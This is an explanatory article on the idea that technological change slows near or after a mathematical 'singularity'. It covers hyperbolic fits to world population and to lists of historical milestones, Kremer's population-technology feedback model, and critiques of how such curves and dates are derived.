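# Slowdown of technological change near or after a singularity

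## What a singularity is, and what it would mean for change to slow down

Change in life and technology has come at shorter and shorter intervals. Microbes were the only life on Earth for some two billion years, while farming is about 11,000 years old, the steam engine about 250 and the transistor less than 80. Several researchers have fitted mathematical curves to this record, and some of the curves rise to infinity at a date in the 21st century, which these researchers call a singularity. No count of people or inventions can become infinite, so these curves must stop matching events by then. Many who fitted such curves conclude that the long acceleration is about to end, or ended some decades ago. Writers on machine intelligence use "singularity" to mean nearly the opposite, a burst of change faster than any before it.

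The idea of a slowdown near or after a singularity comes mainly from Big History (the study of the past since the Big Bang as a single story), technological forecasting and the economics of growth.

### Two meanings of one word

A *technological singularity* is a supposed period of change so fast that nobody can foresee life after it. In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with his colleague John von Neumann about progress so fast that it seemed to approach "some essential singularity in the history of the race". In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good proposed a mechanism. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of the cleverest human. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better one, and Good called the result an intelligence explosion. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming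 Technological Singularity*, put Good's machine at the centre of the idea. He predicted that technology would create greater-than-human intelligence, probably between 2005 and 2030, and that beyond that point "our models must be discarded". Vinge remarked that von Neumann seemed to have ordinary progress in mind, whereas he himself considered superhuman intelligence essential to the singularity. Without it, he thought, people would get only a glut of technical riches.

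A *mathematical singularity* is a point at which a value grows without limit, as 1 divided by a number does when that number shrinks towards zero. If a formula for population or invention divides by a quantity that reaches zero on some date, the formula gives an infinite value on that date, so it must fail before then.

In *An overview of models of technological singularity* (2009), the philosopher Anders Sandberg counted nine meanings of "singularity" in the literature. He complained that people who confuse technological singularities with mathematical ones dismiss the technological ones as unphysical. One of the nine meanings is literally infinite progress, though he commented that few if any writers find this plausible. Another is the *inflection point*, when growth continues but stops accelerating and begins to slow, so in this sense the singularity is the start of the slowdown.

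### Three curves

*Exponential growth* is growth by a constant percentage. A quantity that starts at 1 and grows by 1% a year reaches 2 after about 70 years, 4 after about 139, and roughly 21,000 after a thousand. Its value is finite at every future date.

In *hyperbolic growth*, the percentage growth rate rises with size. For example, a quantity might grow at 1% a year when its size is 1, 2% when its size is 2, and 4% when its size is 4. It would double after 50 years, again after 25 more, and again after another 12.5. Because each doubling takes half as long as the last, the total time approaches 100 years but never reaches it, so the quantity passes every finite value before year 100. A quantity that starts at 1 and grows exponentially at 1% a year reaches about 2.7 in that time.

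A single equation covers both cases. If *A* is the size of the quantity, its growth per year is

dA/dt = kA^r

where *k* is a constant and *r* expresses how strongly size feeds back into growth. With *r* equal to 1 the growth is exponential, and with any *r* above 1 it reaches infinity at a finite date (the example above has *r* = 2). But a rising growth rate is not enough to prove a hyperbola. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a mathematical paper on AI systems that improve AI, gives the case of a quantity that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next, 30% in the one after, and so on. That quantity outruns every exponential and still has a finite value on every date.

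*Logistic growth*, or the S-curve, has a ceiling. Sandberg writes it for knowledge as dX/dt = r(K − X)X, where *X* is what people know, *K* is all they could ever know, and *r* is now a constant that sets the pace. As *X* nears *K*, growth falls toward zero. With a ceiling of 100, a logistic quantity might stand at 11, 20, 33, 50, 67, 80 and 89 in successive decades. The gain per decade rises from 9 to 17 and then falls back to 9, with the inflection point at 50. Percentage growth falls throughout, from 80% in the first decade to 11% in the last. Two people can therefore disagree by decades about when the same S-curve began to slow, because one measures absolute gains and the other percentage growth.

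### A formula that fails in 2029

A *milestone* is an event that somebody counts as a major step in the history of life or technology, such as the first cells, agriculture or the printing press. Take the number of years from one milestone to the next, divide 1 by it, and the result is the *milestone rate*, in milestones per year. The Russian scholar Andrey Korotayev did this with a list that runs from the origin of the Milky Way to the internet. Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, found that a hyperbola fits the rates closely. Rounded, it is

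y = 2/(2029 − t)

where *y* is the milestone rate and *t* the calendar year. In the year 29 the formula gives 2/2000, or one milestone per thousand years. In 1829 it gives 2/200, one per century. The rate reaches one per decade in 2009, one per five years in 2019 and one per year in 2027. For 2029 the formula requires a division by zero and has no value at all, and for later years it gives negative rates, which mean nothing.

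Taken literally, the formula puts each new milestone halfway between the previous one and 2029. If one falls in 1829, the next ones fall in 1929, 1979, 2004 and 2016, and the gaps then shrink to a few years, a few months and a few hours. Infinitely many milestones would have to occur before the end of the decade. That can't happen, so the formula must fail by 2029, but it doesn't show how long before then it will fail or what pattern will replace it.

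### Why neither singularity implies the other

Korotayev's formula contains only the calendar year and two constants. It has no term for computers or intelligence, and the same constants apply to the age of the dinosaurs and the age of steam. When the formula fails, change might settle at a steady pace, slow down, or accelerate in some new way. Sandberg compares this with the singularities in Newton's and Einstein's equations for gravity, which physicists treat as limits of the theory and not as events. Korotayev reads 2029 as the sign of an inflection point. His precedent is world population, which followed a hyperbola towards infinity in November 2026 until growth left that curve in the early 1970s and began to slow. This is good evidence that hyperbolic trends break down, but weaker evidence of what happens to technology afterwards, since births and inventions need not respond to the same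 limits.

Runaway machine intelligence also does not require any quantity to become infinite at a finite date. Each generation of AI systems takes some time to design and train. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* proves that if this time cannot shrink below some minimum, only finitely many generations fit into any finite period, so no mathematical singularity can occur, however much each generation improves on the last. Capabilities could still grow faster than any exponential. The paper also describes the reverse case, in which a measure becomes infinite with little consequence. When a machine stops making errors on one kind of task, its average time between errors on that task becomes infinite, but the machine may still be worse than a person at everything else.

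The inventor Ray Kurzweil has done more than anyone to blur the two meanings. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) claimed that evolution uses the products of each stage to build the next, that technology continues this process, and that progress therefore speeds up exponentially. He argued that success also attracts more resources, which adds a second layer of exponential growth, and that when one method, such as shrinking transistors, eventually exhausts its potential, another takes over. His best evidence was a series of 49 calculators and computers from the 20th century, in which computing speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by the time he wrote.

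He generalised from this to technology as a whole, assuming that its rate of progress doubles every decade. The 21st century would then bring about 20,000 years of progress, measured at the 2001 pace. (Counting each decade at the pace reached by its end gives about 20,500 years.) He used "the Singularity" to mean change so rapid that it represents "a rupture in the fabric of human history". But he conceded in the same essay that mathematically there is "no discontinuity, no rupture", and that growth rates stay finite.

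The law generalises from selected data series, and its weakest part is the step from computers to everything else. Its mathematics also depends on an assumption that Kurzweil did not defend. Sandberg points out that in Kurzweil's equations the resources for computing grow at a fixed exponential rate, regardless of knowledge. But if knowledge increases those resources even slightly, the equations produce a mathematical singularity. Korotayev objects that a hyperbola, not an exponential, fits the milestones Kurzweil published.

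Whether change counts as slowing depends on whether it is compared with exponential or hyperbolic growth. A rate that doubles every decade and Korotayev's hyperbola both rise from one milestone per ten years in 2009 to one per five in 2019. The hyperbola doubles again by 2024, but the exponential doesn't until 2029. Kurzweil added that the doubling time itself gets shorter, which would narrow this gap. Still, a steady doubling every decade is a slowdown compared with the hyperbola, even though most people would call it very fast acceleration.

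### Four things that people call a slowdown

The word can refer to at least four different futures. The table gives invented figures for each, starting from one milestone per decade, the formula's rate for 2009.

| What happens | Years between milestones in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2049 | Level of technology |
|---|---|---|
| The formula continues | 10, 5, no value, no value | Cannot happen |
| The rate rises but falls behind the hyperbola | 10, 8, 6, 4 | Rises faster and faster |
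| The rate stays constant | 10, 10, 10, 10 | Rises steadily |
| The rate falls | 10, 12, 15, 25 | Rises more and more slowly |
| Technology stops or people lose it | 10, then no more milestones | Flat or falling |

Technological change is certain to fall behind a hyperbola eventually, because the hyperbola reaches infinity in a finite time, so proving only that it will fall behind shows very little about the future.

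We would expect a constant rate of milestones if some step in invention takes a minimum time that nobody can shorten. If each milestone doubled output, that constant rate would mean constant percentage growth. An economist would consider this normal, but a historian who had expected the rate to keep rising hyperbolically would see the end of an acceleration that began with life.

Most Big History authors who predict a slowdown mean that the rate of change will fall. Korotayev told IQ.HSE, a site of the Higher School of Economics in Moscow, that world-changing inventions will keep appearing and that the 2030s will be more productive than the 2010s, but that the trend over centuries is downward. Refuting him would therefore take evidence that such inventions are arriving at shorter intervals, not just a list of impressive new ones. The start of such a decline can be undramatic. LePoire notes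 in *Tickling the Dragon's Tail of Complexity* that the growth rate of world population peaked at about 2.2% a year in the 1960s, and that the population has kept rising since.

Vinge also described an outright stop, which would follow if machines never "woke up". Engineers would fail to automate increasingly complex chip design, hardware would stop improving, and people would enjoy a golden age that was also "an end of progress". Losing technology, as when a society collapses, is more drastic still, and none of the milder cases implies it.

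Disputes about the slowdown often arise from these differences. One side shows that growth has dropped below an old trend, and the other correctly replies that technology is still advancing.

### What complexity is supposed to measure

Many of these writers describe the acceleration as a rise in *complexity*, roughly the number and variety of parts and connections in a system. LePoire, who relies on the notion throughout, admits that it "is not well defined or measured". Computer scientists have exact definitions of complexity for algorithms and data compression, but nobody has one that covers cells, cities and economies.

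Counting parts and connections comes closest to the ordinary meaning of complexity, but the count depends on the level of detail. A chip is one component to a car maker and billions of transistors to its designer. Energy flow is easier to measure. The astrophysicist Eric Chaisson argued that more complex systems need more energy to maintain themselves, and he compared systems by the energy that passes through each gram. LePoire's counterexample is the human brain, which is among the most complex objects known but runs on about 20 watts, a fifth of what an old light bulb used. The gap is even wider per gram, because the bulb is far lighter than the brain.

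A third approach, which LePoire takes from the archaeologist Joseph Tainter, compares what a society puts into additional organisation with what it gets in return. This helps in asking when complexity stops being worth having, but it measures the burden of complexity rather than its amount. The milestone rate gives exact numbers, so it can give a date. It treats every milestone as an equal step or, in the work of the forecaster Theodore Modis, infers the size of each step from the wait for the next. Either way, the result depends on who chose the milestones, and Sandberg warns that recent events are better recorded and seem more dramatic to the people choosing.

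None of these measures has won general acceptance, partly because they can give opposite results. According to LePoire, research in fundamental physics has become harder and more expensive while the theory has become simpler. Whether physics has grown more complex therefore depends on whether one measures the research or the theory.

Evidence can help show whether acceleration ends before, at or after the date given by the fitted curves, and why. Korotayev holds that it ended decades before 2029. He and his colleagues also expect a further wave of innovation from about 2030, with its own singularity around 2106, give or take 20 or 30 years. Kurzweil expected acceleration to continue throughout this century. Choosing between these views requires knowing what drove the acceleration and whether that cause is still at work.

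## How population and technology sped each other up until about 1970

One explanation for the long acceleration is a feedback loop between population and technology. More people produce more inventions, better technology lets the same land feed more people, and the larger population then invents even faster. The main evidence is the record of world population up to about 1970.

### From the loop to a hyperbola

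Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, wrote the loop as an economic model. It starts with output, which depends on technology and on the number of people working a fixed amount of land:

Y = A p^α

Here *Y* is output, *A* the level of technology and *p* the population. Land is fixed, so α is below 1 and each extra worker adds less output than the one before. Following Thomas Malthus, Kremer assumed that population grows when income per person is above a certain level and shrinks when it is below. An invention therefore makes people richer only until population growth brings income per person back to that level. If α is two-thirds, a 1% improvement in technology eventually supports about 3% more people, since the additional people also work the land.

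The other half of the loop concerns invention. A new plough costs the same to design whether a hundred farmers copy it or a million. If each person has the same chance of inventing something useful, twice as many people will improve technology twice as fast:

growth rate of A = g p

where *g* is the inventiveness of the average person. This applies to all the people who can learn from one another, however slowly, and not to single countries. Kremer's example is Belgium, which is rich because it can use technology that other countries invented.

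Population keeps step with technology, and technology grows in proportion to population. So the percentage growth rate of population must be proportional to population itself. Writing *N* for population and putting the other constants into a single one, *C*, gives

dN/dt = N²/C

This is hyperbolic growth with *r* equal to 2. The easiest way to solve it is to follow 1/*N* instead of *N*. The rate of change of 1/*N* is −(1/N²)(dN/dt), which comes to −1/*C*, a constant. So 1/*N* falls by the same amount every year and must reach zero on some date, *t\**. Before then, 1/*N* equals (t\* − t)/C, and turning this upside down gives

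N = C/(t\* − t)

Population doubles whenever the time left until *t\** halves.

### The forecast for Friday 13 November 2026

Three members of the electrical engineering department at the University of Illinois had fitted this curve to world population a generation earlier. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, gathered 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958, after discarding those that seemed to copy one another. The best fit was

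N = 179 billion/(2026.87 − t)^0.99

The exponent had a margin of error of 0.009, and later authors usually round it to 1. The date had a margin of 5.5 years, too wide to single out a day, so the choice of a Friday the 13th was a joke. The curve typically differed from the estimates by only about 7%.

Von Foerster and colleagues argued that animals mostly compete with their own kind, so crowding slows their growth, whereas humans can talk and so form coalitions against nature that become more effective as they get larger. The model of inventors is Kremer's, although *1960*, a popular Slate Star Codex essay by Scott Alexander, credits it to their paper.

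The paper claims that Charlemagne could have used the formula to predict doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. Extended into the past, the formula absurdly puts the first human about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed. The three authors expected technology to go on feeding everyone, as it always had. They predicted that their great-great-grandchildren would be "squeezed to death" rather than starve, unless people cut the average family to just over two children.

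### Testing the loop

If population and technology sped each other up, larger populations should have grown faster in percentage terms. Kremer checked this against population estimates from 1,000,000 BC to 1990. Growth was below 0.001% a year before farming, about 0.04% from 10,000 BC to the year 1, 0.07% from then until 1600, and 2% in the 1960s. Across 37 periods, annual growth was about 0.52 percentage points higher for each additional billion people. This relation would not have appeared if technology had advanced at a pace unrelated to population.

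Kremer's calculations count against the idea that technology accelerated because each invention made the next one easier, regardless of population. He found that this could reproduce the population record only if doubling technology made its growth rate eight times higher. Technology had roughly doubled since the Second World War without any such increase in its growth rate.

He also found a natural experiment. Around 10,000 BC, rising seas flooded the land bridges and nearly ended contact between the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island. If these regions began with similar technology and population densities, the larger ones had more inventors and should have advanced faster. By 1500, their level of technology matched their order of size. The Old World had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, with their cities and calendars, and then by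 the hunter-gatherers of Australia. The Tasmanians lacked boomerangs and spear-throwers, and had even lost the ability to make bone tools. The last inhabitants of Flinders Island had died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. The probability of five regions falling into this order by chance is 1 in 120.

Five cases are very few, and a larger continent has more plants and animals to domesticate as well as more inventors. Kremer's model also fits the order of the regions better than the sizes of the differences between them. To reproduce the Old World's density in 1500, he needed a link between population and growth about six times as strong as the one in his world data. Even then, the model gave the Americas 0.06 people per square kilometre, against an estimated 0.36. The comparison supports the idea that larger isolated groups invent more, but it provides little evidence on whether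 growth was hyperbolic.

### Was the curve ever a hyperbola?

Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, traced Kremer's population figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC to one speculative paragraph in an older book. Other long series provide only a limited check on Kremer's figures because they overlap with his. What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) notes that Angus Maddison, whose estimates are widely used by economists, relied heavily on Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones for the period before 1500. They were also Kremer's main source. Brad De Long's series for world output takes its early population figures from Kremer.

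Kremer partly answered this by arguing that random errors should hide the relation he found, not create it. If scholars undercount the population in one century, growth into the next looks faster than it was, so a small population appears to go with rapid growth, which is the opposite of what the loop predicts. This argument doesn't cover errors that follow the expectations of whoever compiled the figures. But Kremer thought McEvedy and Jones expected population to jump after each great invention and then level off, which is quite different from his loop.

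Paul Christiano, who favours continuous acceleration, conceded in his reply to Garfinkel that even a modest error in a population estimate can matter a great deal. In Kremer's table the world had 4 million people in 10,000 BC, 170 million in the year 1 and 425 million in 1500, so average growth rose from 0.037% a year in the first period to 0.061% in the second. If the true figure for the year 1 was 255 million, one and a half times as high, growth instead slowed from 0.042% to 0.034%.

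Garfinkel concluded that a single jump in growth around the Industrial Revolution fits the historical record at least as well as a smooth hyperbola. Hanson (2000) had already described history as a few separate modes of growth, each roughly exponential and much faster than the one before. Christiano objected that such models fit badly after 1500, when the data are best and growth kept accelerating, even though their extra adjustable constants should make them fit better.

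Settling this requires a standard for how far history may stray from a curve before the curve counts as wrong. Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, set one for the value of everything the world produced from 10,000 BC to 2019. In his model, growth can accelerate as the economy gets larger, but random shocks also affect it. Their effects carry forward, so a plague in one century leaves the next with a smaller economy. He ran the model thousands of times to see what range of histories it allows. Starting from 2019, the median run reached infinity in 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way.

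The model predicted growth poorly in two periods. Fitted only to data up to 1700, it gave just a 5% chance of an economy as large as that of 1820, and later figures up to 1913 were also surprisingly high compared with its predictions. Since 1990, growth has been slower than the model predicts. Roodman concluded that the 19th century probably did break with the past, so his results support Garfinkel on that point.

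In a reply to Garfinkel, Roodman accepted that growth may come in bursts but argued that this matters less than it seems. Garfinkel had mainly tested whether the growth rate rises in direct proportion to size. Roodman estimated that it rises with size to the power of about 0.55, and any power above zero leads to infinite size at a finite date. Bursts don't rule out an explosion either, and Hanson himself expected that another growth mode could begin within a century, with an economy that doubles in days or weeks.

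The acceleration is hard to doubt, because no plausible error in the estimates could explain the difference between growth in the Stone Age and growth in the 1960s. The exact shape of the curve before 1500 is much less certain, so a date calculated from it is not very reliable.

### The break

The end of the trend falls in a period with good data. Korotayev rounds the exponent to 1 and the date to 2027, and uses

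N = 215,000/(2027 − t)

with *N* in millions. The table sets this formula beside Kremer's figures up to 1990 and rounded modern ones after that.

| Year | Formula (millions) | Estimated population (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BC | 18 | 4 |
| 1 | 106 | 170 |
| 1500 | 408 | 425 |
| 1800 | 947 | 900 |
| 1900 | 1,693 | 1,625 |
| 1970 | 3,772 | 3,693 |
| 1990 | 5,811 | 5,333 |
| 2020 | 30,714 | fewer than 8,000 |
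| 2026 | 215,000 | a little over 8,000 |

Between 1000 and 1970, the formula accounts for 99.6% of the variation in the population estimates. That percentage somewhat overstates how well the formula fits, because the large recent populations dominate the calculation. For 10,000 BC, the formula gives a figure more than four times too high.

The break appears sooner in the growth rate than in population size. To stay on Korotayev's curve, population would have had to grow by about 1.6% a year in the 1960s, 1.9% in the 1970s and 2.4% in the 1980s. In Kremer's figures, it grew by 2.0%, 1.9% and 1.8% a year in those decades. According to Roodman, the rate had fallen to half its 1968 peak by 2020.

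Disagreements about the date of the break come partly from the choice of constants. Willms's *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* notes that in 1994 the world still had more people than the 1960 equation predicted. That equation gives about 3.3 billion for 1970, roughly 400 million too few, and its predictions took decades to catch up with the actual population. With either set of constants, growth stopped accelerating more than fifty years before the predicted date of infinite population.

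### Why more technology stopped producing more people

Population stopped following the hyperbola because of the *demographic transition*, in which death rates fall first and birth rates fall later, and not because of famine or a shortage of inventions. While deaths are falling and births remain high, population grows unusually fast, as it did in the 1950s and 1960s. Growth slows once families become smaller.

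Kremer's full model shows how the loop could bring this about by itself. The simple version assumes that population catches up with technology at once, but people can have only so many children. While technology improved by a tiny fraction of a percent each year, births could easily keep pace and income hardly rose. The loop kept speeding technology up until population could no longer keep up, and income began a lasting rise. At low incomes, a small rise in income leads to more surviving children. At higher incomes, it leads to fewer. Kremer lists several reasons, including that parents, especially women, give up more in wages for time spent on children, and that parents and children stay longer in education.

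Families shrank to roughly the size that von Foerster and colleagues had called for in 1960, although they had thought this would take a deliberate system of population control. Richer societies kept inventing, but the gains raised incomes instead of population. Alexander says that industrial society makes tractors where farming society made people, and that "tractors can't invent things", though he adds that AI might.

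This makes population the first case in which a trend towards a singularity has visibly ended. The trend ended well short of infinity and without a catastrophe, because a condition it depended on no longer held.

The economy's response was milder. According to Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, income per person in the leading economies has grown at a constant rate for about 150 years, while growth in world output has sped up over the last 10,000 years. He argues that the same theory explains both if it includes the demographic transition. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* explains that in the most plausible models, each new idea takes more effort than the last, so even steady growth requires an exponentially growing population. Growth can accelerate only if extra output also produces extra people.

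If each invention in Kremer's equations adds a fixed amount to technology instead of a fixed percentage, percentage gains get harder as technology advances. Population still goes to infinity as long as more technology means more people, but along a gentler curve. Once that link is gone, the growth rate of technology eventually becomes proportional to the growth rate of population. If population then stopped growing, and no larger share of it went into research, technology would still improve, but by a smaller percentage each year.

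## Dating a singularity from lists of milestones

Population figures can test for acceleration only as far back as humans have existed. To follow the curve back to the origin of life, several researchers have counted milestones instead. Korotayev's formula, which gives an impossible value in 2029, comes from such a list. The formula fits the list almost perfectly, but the close fit is weaker evidence than it looks.

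### How a list becomes a date

Modis (2002), in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, collected 302 dates from thirteen lists of major events. His sources included the astronomer Carl Sagan, the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the biochemist Paul Boyer, and he wrote the thirteenth list himself. He took the peak of each cluster of dates as a single milestone, which gave him 28 milestones, from the Big Bang to the internet. Kurzweil left out the Big Bang and charted the other 27 in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005).

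Kurzweil plotted the wait from each milestone to the next. Korotayev used the milestone rate instead, as the Russian physicist Alexander Panov had done. For example, the steam engine, dated to about 1775, came 125 years before the next milestone on Modis's list, so the rate at that date is 1/125, or 0.008 milestones a year.

It remains to find *t\**, the date at which the curve goes to infinity. For any candidate date, one can work out how many years before it each milestone fell and fit a curve that relates the rates to those years. The best candidate is the one that leaves the smallest total error. For Modis's milestones it was 2029, and the curve was

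y = 2.054/(2029 − t)^1.003

Korotayev dropped the exponent because it is so close to 1. The table compares some of the listed waits with those the simplified formula gives.

| Milestone on Modis's list | Years before 2000 | Years to the next milestone | Years according to the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin of life | 4 billion | 2 billion | 1.9 billion |
| First mammals, birds and dinosaurs | 210 million | 71 million | 102 million |
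| First stone tools | 2.2 million | 1.6 million | 1.1 million |
| Agriculture | 11,000 | 6,093 | 5,370 |
| Printing press, discovery of the New World | 539 | 314 | 277 |
| Steam engine | 225 | 125 | 124 |
| Modern physics, car, aeroplane | 100 | 50 | 63 |
| Structure of DNA, transistor, nuclear energy | 50 | 45 | 38 |
| Internet, human genome | 5 | none listed | 17 |

R², the share of the variation that a curve accounts for, is 0.999 here, where 1 would be a perfect fit.

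### Other lists and other dates

Panov drew up his own list in Moscow at about the same time, and he and Modis were unaware of each other's work. Panov (2005), in *Scaling law of the biological evolution*, named nineteen "biospheric revolutions". They begin with the origin of life and include the poisoning of early microbes by oxygen, the extinction of the dinosaurs, the first empires, the fall of the Western Roman Empire and, in 1950, the information revolution. He found that the time left before *t\** shrinks by a factor of about 2.67 from each revolution to the next. His best fit put *t\** in 2004, give or take 15 years. He described this as a summary of the record, not a basis for serious predictions about the far future.

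Korotayev applied his method to an earlier version of Panov's list, which had slightly different dates and one extra event, dated 1991. He obtained 2027, with a constant of 1.886, an exponent of 1.01 and again an R² of 0.999. His date and Panov's are therefore 23 years apart, although the lists are nearly the same. Panov had fitted the date of each revolution to its number in the sequence, while Korotayev fitted the rates. Sergey Grinchenko, another Russian researcher, had already calculated 1981 with a third method in a 2001 paper. Grinin, Korotayev and colleagues have since obtained 2018 and 2106 from the history of technology.

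The dates differ so much partly because most milestones contain almost no information about *t\**. Moving *t\** by a century changes the time between it and the origin of life by one part in 40 million. Only the last few milestones matter, and they give different dates. If we keep the constant at 2.054, the wait that began with the printing press gives a *t\** of 2106. The wait after the steam engine gives 2032, the one after modern physics 2003, and the one after the transistor 2042.

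The data are also weakest for the most recent milestones. Modis wrote his own list partly because only one of the other twelve, Sagan's, covered the 20th century, and that one had its own problems. So the milestones that most affect the date are mainly the choices of one man, writing in about 2000.

### A hyperbola made by halving

Suppose that milestones fall 8,000, 4,000, 2,000 and 1,000 years before some date *t\**. The waits between them are 4,000, 2,000 and 1,000 years. Each wait is half the time left until *t\** when the wait began, so the rate of milestones, which is 1 divided by the wait, equals 2 divided by the time left. This is Korotayev's hyperbola, with a constant of 2 and an exponent of exactly 1.

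The same thing happens with any other fixed ratio. Let *x* be the time left at one milestone and *x*/α the time left at the next. The wait is x − x/α, so the milestone rate is

y = (α/(α − 1))/x

Korotayev wrote that the exponents impressed him even more than the closeness of the two dates. But any list whose milestones get closer to *t\** by a steady factor α must give an exponent of 1. The value of α changes only the constant, which is 2 when α is 2 and 1.5 when α is 3.

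The constant depends largely on the length of the list. The span from ten billion years ago to five years ago covers a little over nine powers of ten. If 27 milestones divide that span into equal ratios, each is about 2.3 times as old as the next, and the formula gives a constant of about 1.8. Ten milestones would give 1.1 and a hundred would give about 5. Modis and Boyer both set out to name the 25 most important milestones in the history of the universe, and Panov's list isn't much shorter. This largely explains why both constants came out near 2. The constant also depends on which point in the wait between milestones each rate is assigned to. Korotayev uses the start, and reports that using the middle brings the constant closer to 1.

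R² is high for a related reason. The horizontal axis shows the time from a milestone to *t\**, and the vertical axis shows the rate, which is calculated from the wait until the next milestone. If the time left before *t\** shrinks by a factor of two or three from each milestone to the next, the wait is always a large part of the time left, so the two axes partly measure the same thing. In Modis's list, the wait after the first stone tools is about 50% longer than the formula gives, and the wait after the first mammals is 30% shorter. These errors barely affect R² because they are tiny compared with the range of the data, from two billion years to 45 years. Even 27 dates scattered at random along a logarithmic scale would typically give an R² of about 0.97.

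Korotayev ran into the same problem in a later article, *Complexity growth patterns in the Big History* (2024). He fitted a hyperbola to the rate of change in the early universe, where major changes came at longer and longer intervals after the Big Bang, and got an R² of 0.999996. He conceded that this "seems too good" and that it follows from the definition of the rate, which is 1 divided by the gap between changes. For example, one phase ended after 10 seconds and the next after 1,000. The gap of 990 seconds is almost the same as the time since the Big Bang, so the rate is bound to be close to 1 divided by that time. He did not extend the objection to the lists of Modis and Panov, where it applies less strongly because successive milestones differ in age by factors of two or three rather than a hundred or more.

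Korotayev then tried a test closer to Panov's. He numbered the cosmic events and compared the numbers with the logarithms of the dates, and R² fell to 0.97. This test is fairer but still easy to pass, because dates in chronological order must rise with their numbers. Twenty dates scattered at random on the logarithmic scale would typically give an R² of about 0.96.

The fits do rule out an even spread of the listed milestones over time. On both lists, milestones become more frequent towards the present, over about eight powers of ten. An R² of 0.999 adds very little to that observation and doesn't explain why the frequency rises.

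### Does the crowding belong to history or to memory?

Sandberg warned of a bias towards recent events. People asked to name the major events of the past will probably list several from the last century and perhaps one from the Jurassic. If the detail they remember fades in proportion to how long ago events happened, they will list about as many events between 100 and 1,000 years ago as between 100 million and a billion years ago, and the list will produce a hyperbola regardless of what actually happened.

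The spacing of milestones can depend heavily on who makes the list, as Sagan's list in Modis's data shows. Sagan compressed the history of the universe into a calendar year, so that a day stood for about 41 million years and a second for about 475 years. His milestones are about 40 million years apart from the first worms to the first apes. Over the last 5,000 years they are about 500 years apart, with no acceleration between the first dynasties of Egypt and the space age. Modis noticed this and suspected that Sagan had simply reported something for each unit of his calendar.

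But Modis's method has a similar weakness. To combine the thirteen lists, he sorted the dates into time buckets whose width grows in proportion to their distance from the present. He chose the buckets so that each would contain one cluster of dates, which became one milestone. The milestones' even spacing on a logarithmic scale is therefore partly a product of the sorting. He had some justification for these buckets, since the 302 dates already crowded towards the present before he sorted them. He had also looked for outside sources because critics objected that his first list, compiled with colleagues in a brainstorming session, might be biased. Using outside sources answers the charge that he picked events to suit his theory, but it doesn't help if the people who wrote them all remember the recent past in more detail.

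Korotayev had serious doubts about such lists and thought that many of the events were badly chosen, dated or described. He changed his mind when two independent lists, by Modis and Panov, gave almost the same formula. Modis used only English-language works by Western scientists. Of the 30 works behind Panov's original list, 18 were by Russian scientists in Russian and nine were Russian translations, and none was a source for Modis. Korotayev used this Russian list because Panov added some articles from the *Britannica*, which Modis had also used, to the English version. Only one milestone, the origin of life, has practically the same name and date in both lists. Between 400 million and 150,000 years ago, Modis has ten milestones and Panov seven, and few of them match.

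This is a good answer to the suspicion that one man copied the other or that both relied on the same textbook. But both men looked back from about the year 2000, as did most of the writers they drew on. Geologists and historians in both Moscow and the West divide the recent past into shorter periods than the distant past. The disagreement between the lists can also count against Korotayev. If the compilers chose mostly different events and still produced the same curve, either the law is so strong that any reasonable choice of events reveals it, or the curve comes from the way people space their choices.

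A further problem with Panov's list is that its periods for human history follow those of the historian Igor Diakonov and the physicist Sergei Kapitza. Diakonov had already argued that history was accelerating towards a singularity in the near future, and Kapitza had proposed that its phases shorten by a factor of 2.5 to 3, a range that includes Panov's factor of 2.67. Panov was open about all this. He wrote that no exact method exists for selecting biospheric revolutions, presented the list as a hypothesis, and allowed that each date could move by up to 30%.

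A better test would compare lists from different centuries. If the crowding comes from memory, *t\** should always fall soon after the compiler's own time, but if it comes from history, a compiler in 1800 should have found roughly the same date as Modis. Cutting Modis's list off at 1800 wouldn't work, because he chose the older milestones with two more centuries of hindsight. Korotayev mentions an early attempt by the American historian Henry Adams, who in 1909 calculated the date of a singularity from human history and got 1921 in one version and 2025 in another. The first date fits the memory explanation and the second fits Korotayev's view, so Adams's results don't favor either.

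Better memory of recent events can't explain all of the acceleration in lists of milestones. Nobody thinks that several industrial revolutions happened 30,000 years ago and left no trace, and population growth is independent evidence that change sped up.

### What would happen at the date

Even researchers who accept a date in this century disagree about what it means. Akop Nazaretyan, a Russian scholar of Big History, expected a transition more profound than the rise of farming or industry around the middle of the century, when the hyperbola "turns into a vertical". Korotayev objected that nobody had calculated a mid-century date from these lists. Panov had calculated 2004, and soon turned to studying how scientific and technological growth slows down. Kurzweil put the singularity in 2045 and forecast that computers would reach human-level intelligence in 2029. Korotayev's formula has no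 term for computers, so its match with Kurzweil's 2029 forecast supports neither date.

Korotayev's main argument for reading the date as an inflection point is the precedent of population. LePoire (2023), in *Insights from General Complexity Evolution for Our Current Situation*, draws the same lesson, that no real trend continues all the way to its singularity. The precedent is more relevant if milestones and population are parts of one process. To show that they are, Korotayev cites calculations by Alexey Fomin, who found that population grew by a factor of about 2.8 between one of Panov's revolutions and the next, while the intervals between revolutions shrank by about the same factor. If population follows a hyperbola, it multiplies by 2.8 whenever the time left until *t\** shrinks by a factor of 2.8. If each such multiplication brings one revolution, the revolutions must follow a hyperbola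 with the same *t\**.

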